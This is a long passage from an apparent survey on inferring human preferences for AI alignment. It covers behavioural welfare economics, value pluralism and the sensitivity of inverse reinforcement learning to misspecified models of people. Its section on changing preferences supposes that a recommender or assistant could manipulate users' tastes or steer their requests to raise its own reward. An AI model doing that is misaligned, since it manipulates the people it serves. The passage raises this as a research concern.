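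The same rule applies to people whose preferences reverse with time. In the lunch example of Evans and colleagues, the naive walker chooses the café from a distance and a donut at the shop door, and their observer concludes that she prefers the café. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while others would trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Choices alone can't settle which to trust, so Bernheim and Rangel would leave the comparison between café and donut open unless someone could justify excluding one of the choices.

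Bernheim and Rangel's approach still needs normative assumptions, because someone has to decide which conditions are ancillary. They accept that analysts may make this decision differently. They also allow analysts to disregard choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. As an analyst excludes more choices, the method gives more verdicts but relies less on choice alone.

### The rational agent inside the shell

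Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect self-control. Critics and supporters call this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes a similar division when it separates a person's reward function from the planner that pursues it badly.

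One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. The median value placed on a mug was $7.12 among students who already had one and $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money. Being told that you own a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

To test whether better reasoning would help, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent item without an error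 in reasoning.

One reply is that a fully rational agent must have a preference between every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one. But Joe hasn't invented it, so it wasn't hidden in him all along.

Infante and colleagues make a related objection to correcting biases with a fitted model. Some economists estimate how far a patient's choices depart from a standard theory of risk, remove the departures and use the result to choose a treatment. For example, the patient may give a 1 percent chance more weight than the theory allows, which the economists treat as a reasoning error. But a patient who has just been told that the chance is 1 percent doesn't believe it is higher, so the fitted weight describes her choice rather than a mistaken belief. The same caution applies to an observer that fits a discount rate to a person's behaviour and then calls that person's impatience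 a bias.

They accept purification where an objective ranking exists. If two companies sell identical electricity at different prices, for example, paying more is a mistake. They also see nothing wrong with a doctor making a patient's inconsistent answers consistent to get a usable model, provided nobody claims that the patient already had the resulting preferences. They call this more modest practice regularisation.

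Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It can appeal to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it doesn't obviously put a price on the mug, because valuing it at $3.12 in both situations is as consistent as valuing it at $7.12 in both.

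Bernheim has also defended the field against Sugden's criticisms, in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). But in an earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, he no longer fully agreed with his work with Rangel.

### What an AI system might follow instead

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues raise similar doubts about AI. They support better models of people's limited thinking, and Zhi-Xuan had earlier helped build the observer that inferred goals from failed plans. But they argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values, such as honesty, beauty and health.

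They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. The person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to them.
2. They weigh these evaluations against each other, as far as they can.
3. They act on the resulting preferences, which may have gaps.

One of their examples is someone who could stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, adding a small sum of money to one would make the person prefer it, but here it may not. An ordinary reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number.

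Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to learning a reward function for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or travel planning, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. The commuter's choice of route would be one such task. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

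They suggest those standards might include staying uncertain about a person's preferences and being wary of extending them from one context to another. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind a request, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others.

In their view, RLHF already works partly like this. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. These judgements are evidence about a standard for the system's behaviour, so RLHF needn't aim to recover any person's reward function.

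The proposal still requires inference. An assistant has to work out the values behind a request to respect them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it must still learn each user's preferences. The assistant uses those preferences as information instead of maximising them. People also have to agree on the standards. Someone still has to make a normative assumption, but it is now explicit, so others can dispute it.

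### When preferences change

Even someone with clear preferences today may have different ones next year. The learners in earlier sections changed their behaviour because they were discovering how good each option was, while their reward functions stayed the same, so an assistant could aim for what they would want once they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works for changes that come from learning or thinking harder, but not for every change. People's preferences also drift or adapt to what is available, and some people take up an art form so that they come to appreciate it. In these cases, their later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than their earlier ones.

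Behaviour may not show whether a person has discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one. If a woman who disliked jazz loves it after a year of listening, her listening record could be the same in both cases.

It is harder to define which preferences a system should infer when the system itself changes them. Suppose a viewer gets 6 points of enjoyment from a documentary and 4 from a thriller. A month of thrillers would change these figures to 2 and 9, while a month of documentaries would leave them as they are. The film service should show documentaries if it goes by her present tastes, but thrillers if it goes by the tastes she would have after each month, since she would then get 9 points from a thriller after the month of thrillers and only 6 from a documentary after the month of documentaries.

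An observer could infer the viewer's earlier and later tastes perfectly and still not know which to serve. The single reward function R becomes a series, R₁, R₂ and so on, each depending partly on what the system did before. Regret has no definite value until someone chooses which reward function to measure it by. A service that maximises later enjoyment has an incentive to change the viewer's tastes, and her later viewing will then seem to confirm that its choices were good.

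None of the obvious rules avoids the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that serving only a person's current preferences can still shift or manipulate those preferences in undesirable ways. Combining preferences across a lifetime requires deciding how much weight to give past, present and future selves. Ruling out illegitimate influence requires distinguishing it from legitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious how to do that.

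A general assistant might also influence what people ask for. If it adds up its rewards across all instructions, and gets more reward for summarising an email than for planning a wedding, it has a reason to steer its user towards emails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system incomplete preferences, so that it tries to do well at whatever task it has but has no preference between futures in which the user gives it different tasks. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

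### The case that values have a structure

On the opposing view, people's values are more orderly than these examples suggest. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people care about many things their behaviour never shows. Most people have never had to keep a scorpion out of their bedroom, but we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin wouldn't want one there tonight. We infer this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

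De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such unseen values the value generalisation problem. The proposed solution is that people value many things because they expect them to lead to other things they value. An observer can therefore infer values from other values, as well as from actions. In a simple case where the outcome o affects one other outcome, x:

value of o = intrinsic value of o + (expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if o doesn't happen)

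Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her chance of flu is 20 percent without a vaccine and 5 percent with one, so the vaccine raises her expected value from −20 to −5, a gain of 15. If the injection is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 13. An observer that knows how she feels about flu and what she believes about the vaccine can work this out before she has had the chance to get one. Conversely, an observer that sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu.

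Standard IRL might instead conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. That conclusion would predict her behaviour until she became immune. After that, the vaccine would make no difference to her risk and be worth −2, but an assistant that had recorded vaccination as a reward of 13 would still book her an appointment. De Font-Reaulx therefore agrees with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a utility function leaves out why people want things. But De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience studies to argue that people calculate expected value in a basic common currency, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some values can't be converted into one.

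De Font-Reaulx doesn't discuss anchoring, and the argument accounts well for only part of that evidence, the judgements that stayed orderly. Whatever the anchor, people value a better wine more and find a longer noise worse. An anchor is also unlikely to make anyone welcome a scorpion. Arbitrary prices for keyboards hardly matter if the aim is to predict that people would object to a catastrophe they have never faced.

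De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. This definition has difficulty with close trade-offs, because the judgement can depend on the anchor. The man with the keyboard would judge the keyboard differently after different anchors, so the definition doesn't give him a single value for it.

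Values can also be rationally related when the value they derive from is arbitrary. Suppose an irrelevant number led Miriam to count flu as −300 instead of −100. By the same calculation, vaccination would be worth 43 instead of 13. If the trip to the clinic were as bad as losing 20 points, she would go if she counted flu as −300 and stay at home if she counted it as −100. Her values would be consistent in both cases, so their consistency can't show that she had the starting value before someone asked.

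### What would count as success

Suppose the man with no settled price for the keyboard asks an assistant whether to buy it for $30. According to de Font-Reaulx, a successful observer would predict his judgement from what he wants the keyboard for and what he believes it will do. That could be enough to answer him if, for instance, his old keyboard hurts his wrists. An economist who purifies preferences would instead look for the price he would name if he made no errors.

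Bernheim and Rangel would consider it a success to show that his choices are ambiguous at $30 but not at $10 or $70. Infante and colleagues would accept a single price as a simplification, but not as a fact about him. They are more interested in standards that respect people's choices, even inconsistent ones, without relying on underlying preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assistant should understand what the person values, recognise when those values don't determine the answer, and leave the decision to him. Even then, the assistant may influence his decision, because asking whether he would pay $30 gives him an anchor.

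## How much harm a slightly wrong model of the person does

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model distort the preferences inferred from it. If the distortion is also small, each advance in psychology will make inferred preferences more accurate. But if a tiny error can reverse someone's inferred preferences, an observer could predict her behaviour almost perfectly and still give her terrible advice. Simulations have given mixed results. Giles and Chan's observer coped with a roughly correct model of learning, but some robots that assumed the wrong learning rule left people worse off than if they'd had no help.

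The mathematical results seem to conflict too. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) concludes that better models of people should lead to better inferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

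### The worst case

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. Suppose someone can set a heating dial anywhere from 0 to 1. Her taste is described by an unknown number, also between 0 and 1. Near 0 she likes low settings, and near 1 she likes high ones. The observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. She likes low settings and nearly always chooses as the model predicts, but she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a setting in a tiny band at the very top. If the band covers a trillionth of the dial, she lands in it only about six times in 10,000.

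An observer that sees only one of those six choices concludes that she likes high settings, when she actually likes low ones. Only people who like low settings have this quirk, so an observer that knew about it would have drawn the right conclusion from the same choice.

Hong and colleagues prove that, for any record of choices from a continuous range, a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. The person can be as close to the assumed model as we like, and the recorded actions can be her most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible.

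They doubt that this happens much in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the choices the observer happens to see. A record containing only top settings is a very unrepresentative sample of the behaviour of someone who usually turns the heating down.

### When errors stay small

Their positive result depends on a condition called strong log-concavity. This means that if the logarithm of an action's probability is plotted against the unknown number in the reward function, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The curve can then have only one peak, so once increasing the number starts to make an action less likely, increasing it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla.

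If the condition holds for both the person and the model, then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model

The average on the right covers only the situations the person actually gets into, so the model's errors about other situations don't affect it.

Suppose route A is worth 1 more than B to the commuter. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she takes A on 73.1 percent of mornings, but because of a slight habit she actually takes it on 75 percent. The KL divergence between her actual choices and the model's prediction is about 0.0009. If the observer knows that the gap in value lies between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045, and the formula limits the error in the inferred gap to about 0.2. The observer infers a gap of 1.1, so the actual error is 0.1.

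The guarantee gets weaker when people choose very reliably. If the gap could be as large as 7, c falls to 0.0009 and the same small habit could cause an error of up to about 1.4. Someone who takes A on 99.9 percent of mornings behaves almost the same as someone who takes it on 99.99 percent, but the inferred gaps are 6.9 and 9.2.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes a similar problem in systems that learn from comparisons. Suppose people prefer the first of three options to the second 99 percent of the time, and the second to the third 2 percent of the time. Two trained models match the 2 percent exactly and come within about 1 percent of the other figure, at 98.01 and 99.99 percent. The Boltzmann formula then implies that people prefer the first option to the third 50 percent of the time according to one model and 99.5 percent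 according to the other. (The paper gives the higher figure as about 96 percent.)

Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a walker on a three-by-three grid values going up at either w or 10 − w, whichever is larger. Going up is her best move when w is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Her going up is therefore consistent with two very different values of w, and a small error in the model could shift the observer's estimate from one to the other.

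Hong and colleagues also derive limits for two particular mistakes, a wrong discount factor and wrong beliefs about the dynamics. In both cases the limit on the divergence is proportional to the size of the mistake. For the discount factor it is:

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit comes to 500. The commuter's habit produced a divergence of 0.0009, so a limit this high offers no practical reassurance. The case for optimism therefore depends more on the experiments than on these formulas.

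### Grids, a game and ten people

The first experiments used three grids, each eight squares by four, with walls and lava. The demonstrator could walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and 30 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer was given everything except the goal's value, which it had to estimate within a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often moves went astray and headed for the goal even when the route was dangerous. Others discounted the future too steeply and stopped at the waypoint too readily.

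The observer assumed neither bias. Its error grew as the demonstrators' behaviour moved away from its model, but less than proportionally and without a jump.

Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, where the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some demonstrators had false beliefs about how hard the thrusters push sideways. Others were still learning, which the researchers simulated by stopping training early. The results followed the same pattern.

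Finally, ten people played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The more of the human policy a model contained, the more accurately the observer located the pad.

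These results are encouraging, but the tests left little room for large errors. Each had only one unknown number, so the observer in the grids could undervalue the goal but never conclude that the person liked lava or preferred the waypoint for its own sake. In the test with people, the model improved because the researchers mixed the right answer into it. Psychologists instead try to improve a model by adding a bias they think people have, which may not bring the model closer to the truth.

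### A better measure of distance

Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward function by ordinary squared distance. Skalse and Abate object to this measure because it can be large even if the errors are unimportant, or small even if the reward function is wrong about everything important.

Suppose routes A and B are worth 1 and 0 to one commuter and 100 and 0 to another. These reward functions are 99 apart, but both rank A above B. If the routes are instead worth 0.01 and 0 to one commuter and 0 and 0.01 to the other, the reward functions are only 0.014 apart but rank the routes in opposite orders.

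Skalse and Abate use a measure called the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. It takes three steps:

1. For each of the two reward functions, find all the versions that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Keep the smallest version.
2. Divide each of these by its own length, so that both have length 1.
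3. Take half the ordinary distance between them.

The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, changing a policy to improve it under one reward function can't cause a large loss under the other, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some such change will cause a large loss.

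STARC distance is a demanding standard. Suppose route A is worth 1, route B 0.9 and route C 0, but the observer swaps the values of B and C. The STARC distance is 0.82, even though A is still the best route and the mistake matters only if A closes.

Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 between two reward functions very large, and say it means the two are nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. But under their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are 0.71 apart. An inferred reward function at either distance from the true one would be a poor guide to what someone wants.

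### Errors that do no harm

An error in β of any size does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales every gap in value and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate had already proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They also found that no other kind of error always leaves the Boltzmann observer with exactly the right ranking.

But this holds only if the true β is the same everywhere. Suppose the commuter is sleepy in the morning, with a β of 1, and alert in the evening, with a β of 2. If the gap between her routes is 1 at both times, she takes the better one on 73 percent of mornings and 88 percent of evenings. An observer that assumes a single β will conclude that she cares twice as much about her route home as her route to work. Even a uniform error in β matters if an assistant weighs her preferences against someone else's,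 because it changes how strong hers appear.

The 2023 paper is more reassuring when the observer needs only the best policy. In the environment where it watches someone, a Boltzmann observer will find the right policy as long as she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. An observer that assumes perfect choices has no such tolerance for error. The result doesn't help with the smoker in denial or the procrastinator, whose most frequent action may not be the best one.

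### Close calls

The most general negative result in the 2024 paper covers every continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model. In a continuous model, a small enough change in the reward function causes only a small change in what the person does. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person can differ even slightly from such a model, the observer can't guarantee any STARC distance below 1.

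A slightly wrong model can reverse the inferred preference, most simply when the person is nearly indifferent between the options. With β at 1, a commuter who values A at 0.02 more than B takes A on 50.5 percent of mornings, and one who values it at 0.02 less takes it on 49.5 percent. An error of one percentage point in the model's predicted choice rate could make one commuter look like the other.

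That error does little harm, since the wrong route is only 0.02 worse for her. STARC treats it as the largest possible error because it measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst options in that choice. If the observer knew that she preferred one route by at least 0.5, an error of one percentage point couldn't reverse the inferred preference, because she would take that route on at least 62 percent of mornings. Knowing that her reward function contained large numbers wouldn't be enough, because potential shaping can make them arbitrarily large without affecting her choices.

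Getting a person's preference backwards can do harm even when the person seems nearly indifferent. The agent in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example looked indifferent only because its actions barely affected the outcome, and a reversed preference would do great harm wherever its actions had more effect.

### A wrong discount factor

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, although they had expected in their 2023 paper that it would give one. For the standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a STARC distance of at least 0.5.

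Their explanation uses an environment with three states, in which someone can go straight to the end or visit another state on the way. Suppose a woman can go straight home, which is worth 0, or go to a party first. She discounts each step by 0.95, and the observer assumes 0.96. Here are two reward functions she might have:

| | Party | Next morning | Total at 0.95 | Total at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
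| Mild enjoyment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Great party, terrible hangover | 191 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

The party is worth 1 to her in both cases, so with β at 1 she goes 73 percent of the time. The observer uses a discount factor of 0.96 and infers that the party is worth 1 at that factor. If she gets terrible hangovers, the correct value at 0.96 is −1, so the observer has her preference backwards and the STARC distance is 1.

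In general, adding γ₁ × x to the first reward and subtracting x from the second leaves the total unchanged for someone who discounts by γ₁, but changes the total at γ₂ by (γ₁ − γ₂) × x. In the table, x is 200 and the total changes by −2. If the observer had assumed a discount factor of 0.951, x would have to be 2,000 to cause the same reversal, with a party worth 1,901 and a hangover worth −2,000. A smaller error in the discount factor therefore causes the same reversal only when the rewards are larger and almost cancel out.

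Whether the reversal does harm depends on which discount factor should guide the advice. If the woman is right to discount by 0.95, an observer that plans with 0.96 still correctly sends her to the party, because its mistake about her rewards cancels its mistake about her discounting. The advice is wrong if 0.96 is the better standard, as it might be for an assistant that treats some of her impatience as an error. The observer can also go wrong if it infers the rewards with 0.96 and plans with 0.95, because it can't distinguish between reward functions that are equivalent at 0.96 but not at 0.95.

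Long delays can cause similar trouble with less extreme numbers. Suppose saving for a pension costs 16 now and brings a benefit worth 100 in 40 years. A perfectly consistent saver with a discount factor of 0.95 a year declines, because the benefit is worth 12.9 to her today. An observer that assumes a factor of 0.96 infers that she values the pension at less than 82, so it would advise her not to save. But at 0.96, her true value of 100 is worth 19.5 today, and she ought to save. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, so an error of 0.01 would be modest.

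### Wrong dynamics

The same theorem holds for errors about the dynamics, even if only one action in one state has the wrong probabilities. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. One possible reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, going right earns 1 under the first and −1 under the second.

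An observer that is wrong about whether the person expects to slip could therefore get her preferences backwards. This example no longer works if rewards depend only on the state and the action, not on where the person lands, but the problem remains because the bonuses and penalties in potential shaping also depend on where each action is likely to lead.

### How both can be right

The two groups' theorems don't contradict each other, because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate count a model as fragile if its inferences would be badly wrong for even one possible reward function. Hong and colleagues bound the average error for the reward function the person actually has.

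The difference can be large. Suppose each of the two rewards in the party example is equally likely to be any value between −1 and 1. Changing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.96 would then reverse the correct decision in about one case in 400, and no reversal would lose more than 0.01. If the second reward came 40 steps after the first, the proportion would rise to about one in 60.

Real preferences aren't random draws, and nobody has measured how often they are this finely balanced. People probably agonise most over decisions where large costs and benefits nearly cancel, such as whether to move abroad or change career. They are also most likely to want advice on these decisions, so an assistant could meet dangerous cases more often than in a random sample.

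The answer also depends on which reward functions the observer considers. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in both papers that their negative results may not hold if the observer can rule out enough of them. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, an error in the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. Hong and colleagues' tests were nearly as restricted, with only one number unknown. But the restriction has to be true of the person. An observer that assumes hangovers don't matter will avoid the ambiguity in the party example, but it will be wrong about anyone who gets them.

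The two sides largely agree about new environments. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions because they couldn't put an upper limit on the loss from acting on the inferred one. They explain that some environments would amplify even a small disagreement, so no limit is possible without knowing something about where the system will operate. Skalse and Abate likewise found in their 2023 paper that the standard models can't guarantee the best policy under new dynamics, even when the models describe the person correctly.

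Yet researchers often infer preferences in order to use them in new environments. A system that only has to repeat what people already do can imitate them without a reward function. Rawat and Rust explain that economists infer preferences partly to predict the effects of policies with no close historical precedent, and to judge whether those policies would make people better off.

Statisticians had already found similarly mixed results. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result that two very similar models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, and a 2020 result that inference is stable when similarity is measured differently.

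### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has made both positions more precise. The allowance for mistakes in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers a person whose behaviour fits a single reward function close to her true one. When the mistake is a wrong β, the limit on the loss it causes grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20 percent error allows four times the loss of a 10 percent error. (The loss isn't zero, as it was by the STARC measure, because this paper also gives the person credit for acting randomly, in an amount that depends on the assumed β.)

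This condition is very close to one in the pessimistic 2024 paper, where Skalse and Abate prove that using the Boltzmann model causes only small errors in the inferred reward function exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann chooser with a slightly different reward function. The two papers therefore largely agree on when the model is safe to use, but disagree about whether real people meet the condition. The commuter with a slight habit probably does, but the woman with the terrible hangovers doesn't, because the only reward functions that explain her behaviour at the wrong discount factor rank her options in the opposite order.

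*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an observer that can't see the whole situation and has to estimate the rest using slightly wrong dynamics. In simulations where the researchers set the size of the error in these estimates, larger errors generally led to less accurate learned rewards. This supports the optimistic view that the damage is gradual. But collecting more comparisons reduced only the reward error that came from having too little data, not the reward error caused by the wrong estimates.

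Another response is to avoid assuming a model of the person. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the worst case for continuous actions and the 2023 results on misspecification, and proposes learning from data how people's behaviour relates to their rewards. This works only if the people whose preferences the system later infers behave in the same way as those in the training data. Shah and colleagues' attempt to learn people's biases relied on a similar assumption.

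### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment with real people could show how often the dangerous cases arise. Researchers would have to know the true reward function, so they would pay participants by a fixed rule and hide that rule from the observer. The experiment might go as follows:

1. Give each participant a rule with many unknown amounts instead of one. Some payments should come after a delay, and some choices should involve large gains and losses that nearly cancel.
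2. Watch the participants in several environments, and fit a range of models to their choices, from plain Boltzmann noise to models with impatience and false beliefs. Score each model by how well it predicts choices that it wasn't fitted to.
3. Use the reward function inferred with each model to plan in an environment that the observer hasn't seen. Measure how much money the plan loses, as a share of the difference between the best and worst plans.

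If the loss shrinks steadily towards zero for nearly everyone as the models' predictions improve, Hong and colleagues are right in practice. If the models that predict best still produce disastrous plans for some participants, the cases that Skalse and Abate describe are common enough to worry about. The researchers would need to report the worst results as well as the average, because a method that works for 95 people and fails disastrously for five could still have a good average.

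Nisan and Noti's auction experiment had some of these features, but the observer had to infer only one number for each player, and nobody used that number to plan in a different kind of auction. The players' overbidding also points to a difficulty for any experiment of this kind, because judging players' preferences only by the payment rule would count any pleasure in winning as a mistake.

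## Whether what people learn carries over to new situations

Methods that combine behaviour from several settings assume that people are equally competent in all of them, or at least that they make the same kind of error in each. Shah and colleagues' learned planner requires a constant pattern of error, and the two-environment theorems require people to choose almost optimally wherever the observer watches them. The woman who kept turning left because she hadn't heard that the shops had swapped was an invented exception to this assumption, but experiments have found real people choosing poorly after a smaller change, when familiar options appeared in new combinations.

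### Values learned in pairs

In 2021, Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri published an experiment in which 800 people learned the value of abstract symbols by trial and error. Molinaro and Collins (2023) describe the design and reanalyse the results in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*.

The symbols came in four fixed pairs. A win paid 10 points in two pairs and 1 point in the other two. The better symbol in each pair won 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent, so the average payoffs were 7.5 and 2.5 points in the large-prize pairs, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the small-prize pairs. After 120 choices, the experimenters rearranged the symbols into new pairs, and people made another 120 choices.

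People learned the original pairs fairly well, choosing the better symbol 71 percent of the time when the prize was large and 67 percent when it was small. One new pair combined the worse symbol from one original pair, which paid 2.5 on average, with the better symbol from another, which paid 0.75. People chose the symbol that paid 2.5 only 42 percent of the time, even though it paid more than three times as much on average.

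An earlier experiment with 60 people, reported in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018), used prizes and losses of €1 and 10 cents. Across all the new pairings, people chose the better 10-cent symbol 71 percent of the time and the worse €1 symbol 41 percent, although the 10-cent symbol was worth only 7.5 cents on average and the €1 symbol 25 cents. They also chose the better symbol from a losing pair, which had a 25 percent chance of losing 10 cents, more often than the worse symbol from a winning pair, which had a 25 percent chance of winning 10 cents.

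The usual explanation is that people store how good an option is relative to the alternatives beside it. In the simplest version:

relative reward = (reward − lowest reward in the pair) / (highest reward in the pair − lowest reward in the pair)

A win then counts as 1 and a miss as 0, whether the prize is 10 points or 1. The 7.5 and 0.75 symbols both get a stored value of 0.75, and the 2.5 and 0.25 symbols both get 0.25. These values are accurate enough for choosing within each original pair, but they make the 0.75 symbol look better than the 2.5 symbol.

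### Correcting for relative values

Suppose a Boltzmann observer watches someone who chooses at these average rates. She chooses the 2.5 symbol over the 0.75 symbol 42 percent of the time. With β at 1, this implies that the 2.5 symbol is worth 0.32 points less to her, when it actually pays 1.75 points more on average. A different β would change the size of the inferred gap but not its direction. If the observer is given the odds, it must infer that a 10-point win is worth less to her than three 1-point wins. An assistant acting on this inference would swap her 10-point prize for three 1-point prizes.

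A better observer would allow for relative values. Bavard and colleagues' best-fitting model mixes the two kinds of value:

stored value = w × relative value + (1 − w) × absolute value

Here w runs from 0 (fully absolute) to 1 (fully relative). The table shows the formula's predictions when β is 2 and 10 points count as 1 on the absolute scale.

| Choice | Absolute (w = 0) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Relative (w = 1) | People in 2021 |
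|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 over 2.5 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| 0.75 over 0.25 | 52% | 63% | 73% | 67% |
| 2.5 over 0.75 | 59% | 42% | 27% | 42% |

The mixed version matches people's choices closely, but these values of w and β were chosen to fit the data, and the averages include early guesses. If the observer uses these values and treats the worth of the large prize as unknown, it correctly infers from the 42 percent that the large prize is worth about ten times as much as the small one.

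However, this correction is sensitive to the assumed value of w. If the observer assumes that w is 0.4, it infers that the large prize is worth less than six times the small one, but if it assumes 0.6, it infers about 17 times. If w is actually 1, her choices contain no information about the size of the prizes, so the observer can't infer how much more she values 10 points than 1, even with a perfect model of her learning. The observer also has to know which symbols she originally saw together, which a record of her later choices doesn't include.

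These results count against the view that observing people in several environments is enough to infer their preferences. Here, rearranging the options to get new evidence about how people rank them leads us to infer a wrong ranking with high confidence. The results are more consistent with the guarantees for learners, since people came to favour the better symbol in each original pair, as a no-regret guarantee would lead us to expect. But such a guarantee is more limited, because it doesn't cover comparisons between symbols from different pairs.

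### Whether the error stays the same

If everyone stored values in the same partly relative way, an observer could measure w once and use it everywhere. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023) offer some support for this in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*. They repeated the experiment with 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, India, Iran, Japan and Morocco. People chose the 2.5 symbol over the 0.75 symbol only 33 percent of the time, and less than half the time in every country. The rates didn't differ significantly between countries.

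The same people then faced the same choice with the odds and prizes written on cards. This time they chose a 25 percent chance of 10 points over a 75 percent chance of 1 point about 60 percent of the time, so dislike of risk can't explain their earlier choices. This supports the view that better evidence matters more than a better model, since a written description reversed the majority choice without any model of how people learn.

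But the cards also gave a reason to doubt that people's errors are constant. Anlló and colleagues estimated how much each person shrank the larger prize when learning from experience and when choosing between written gambles. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.08, even though the options were identical and the tasks came one after the other. An observer that measured the distortion in one task would therefore learn almost nothing about the distortion in the other.

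The size of the bias also depends on how people learn. In one version of the 2021 experiment, people worked through one pair at a time and saw the payoffs of both symbols. This makes it easier to identify the better symbol in a pair, yet people then chose the 2.5 symbol only about 23 percent of the time in the new pair. Doing well in the original setting did not mean that what people learned would help them elsewhere.

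What people expect to need to know also affects whether their learning carries over. In *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022) asked people to advise manufacturers of replica cars and antiques. Participants sampled sale prices for three pairs of items, then chose which items to make. One group chose only within the original pairs, while the other also had to compare items from different pairs. Everyone then learned about a second set of items in the same way and took a surprise test on every possible pairing.

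The group that had needed to compare across pairs did better on the test, although both groups had learned the second set under identical conditions. The other group tended to prefer an item worth about 280, which had been the better of its pair, to items worth about 300 and 320, which had been the worse of theirs. The first experiment had only 46 people after exclusions, but another with 224 found a smaller difference in the same direction.

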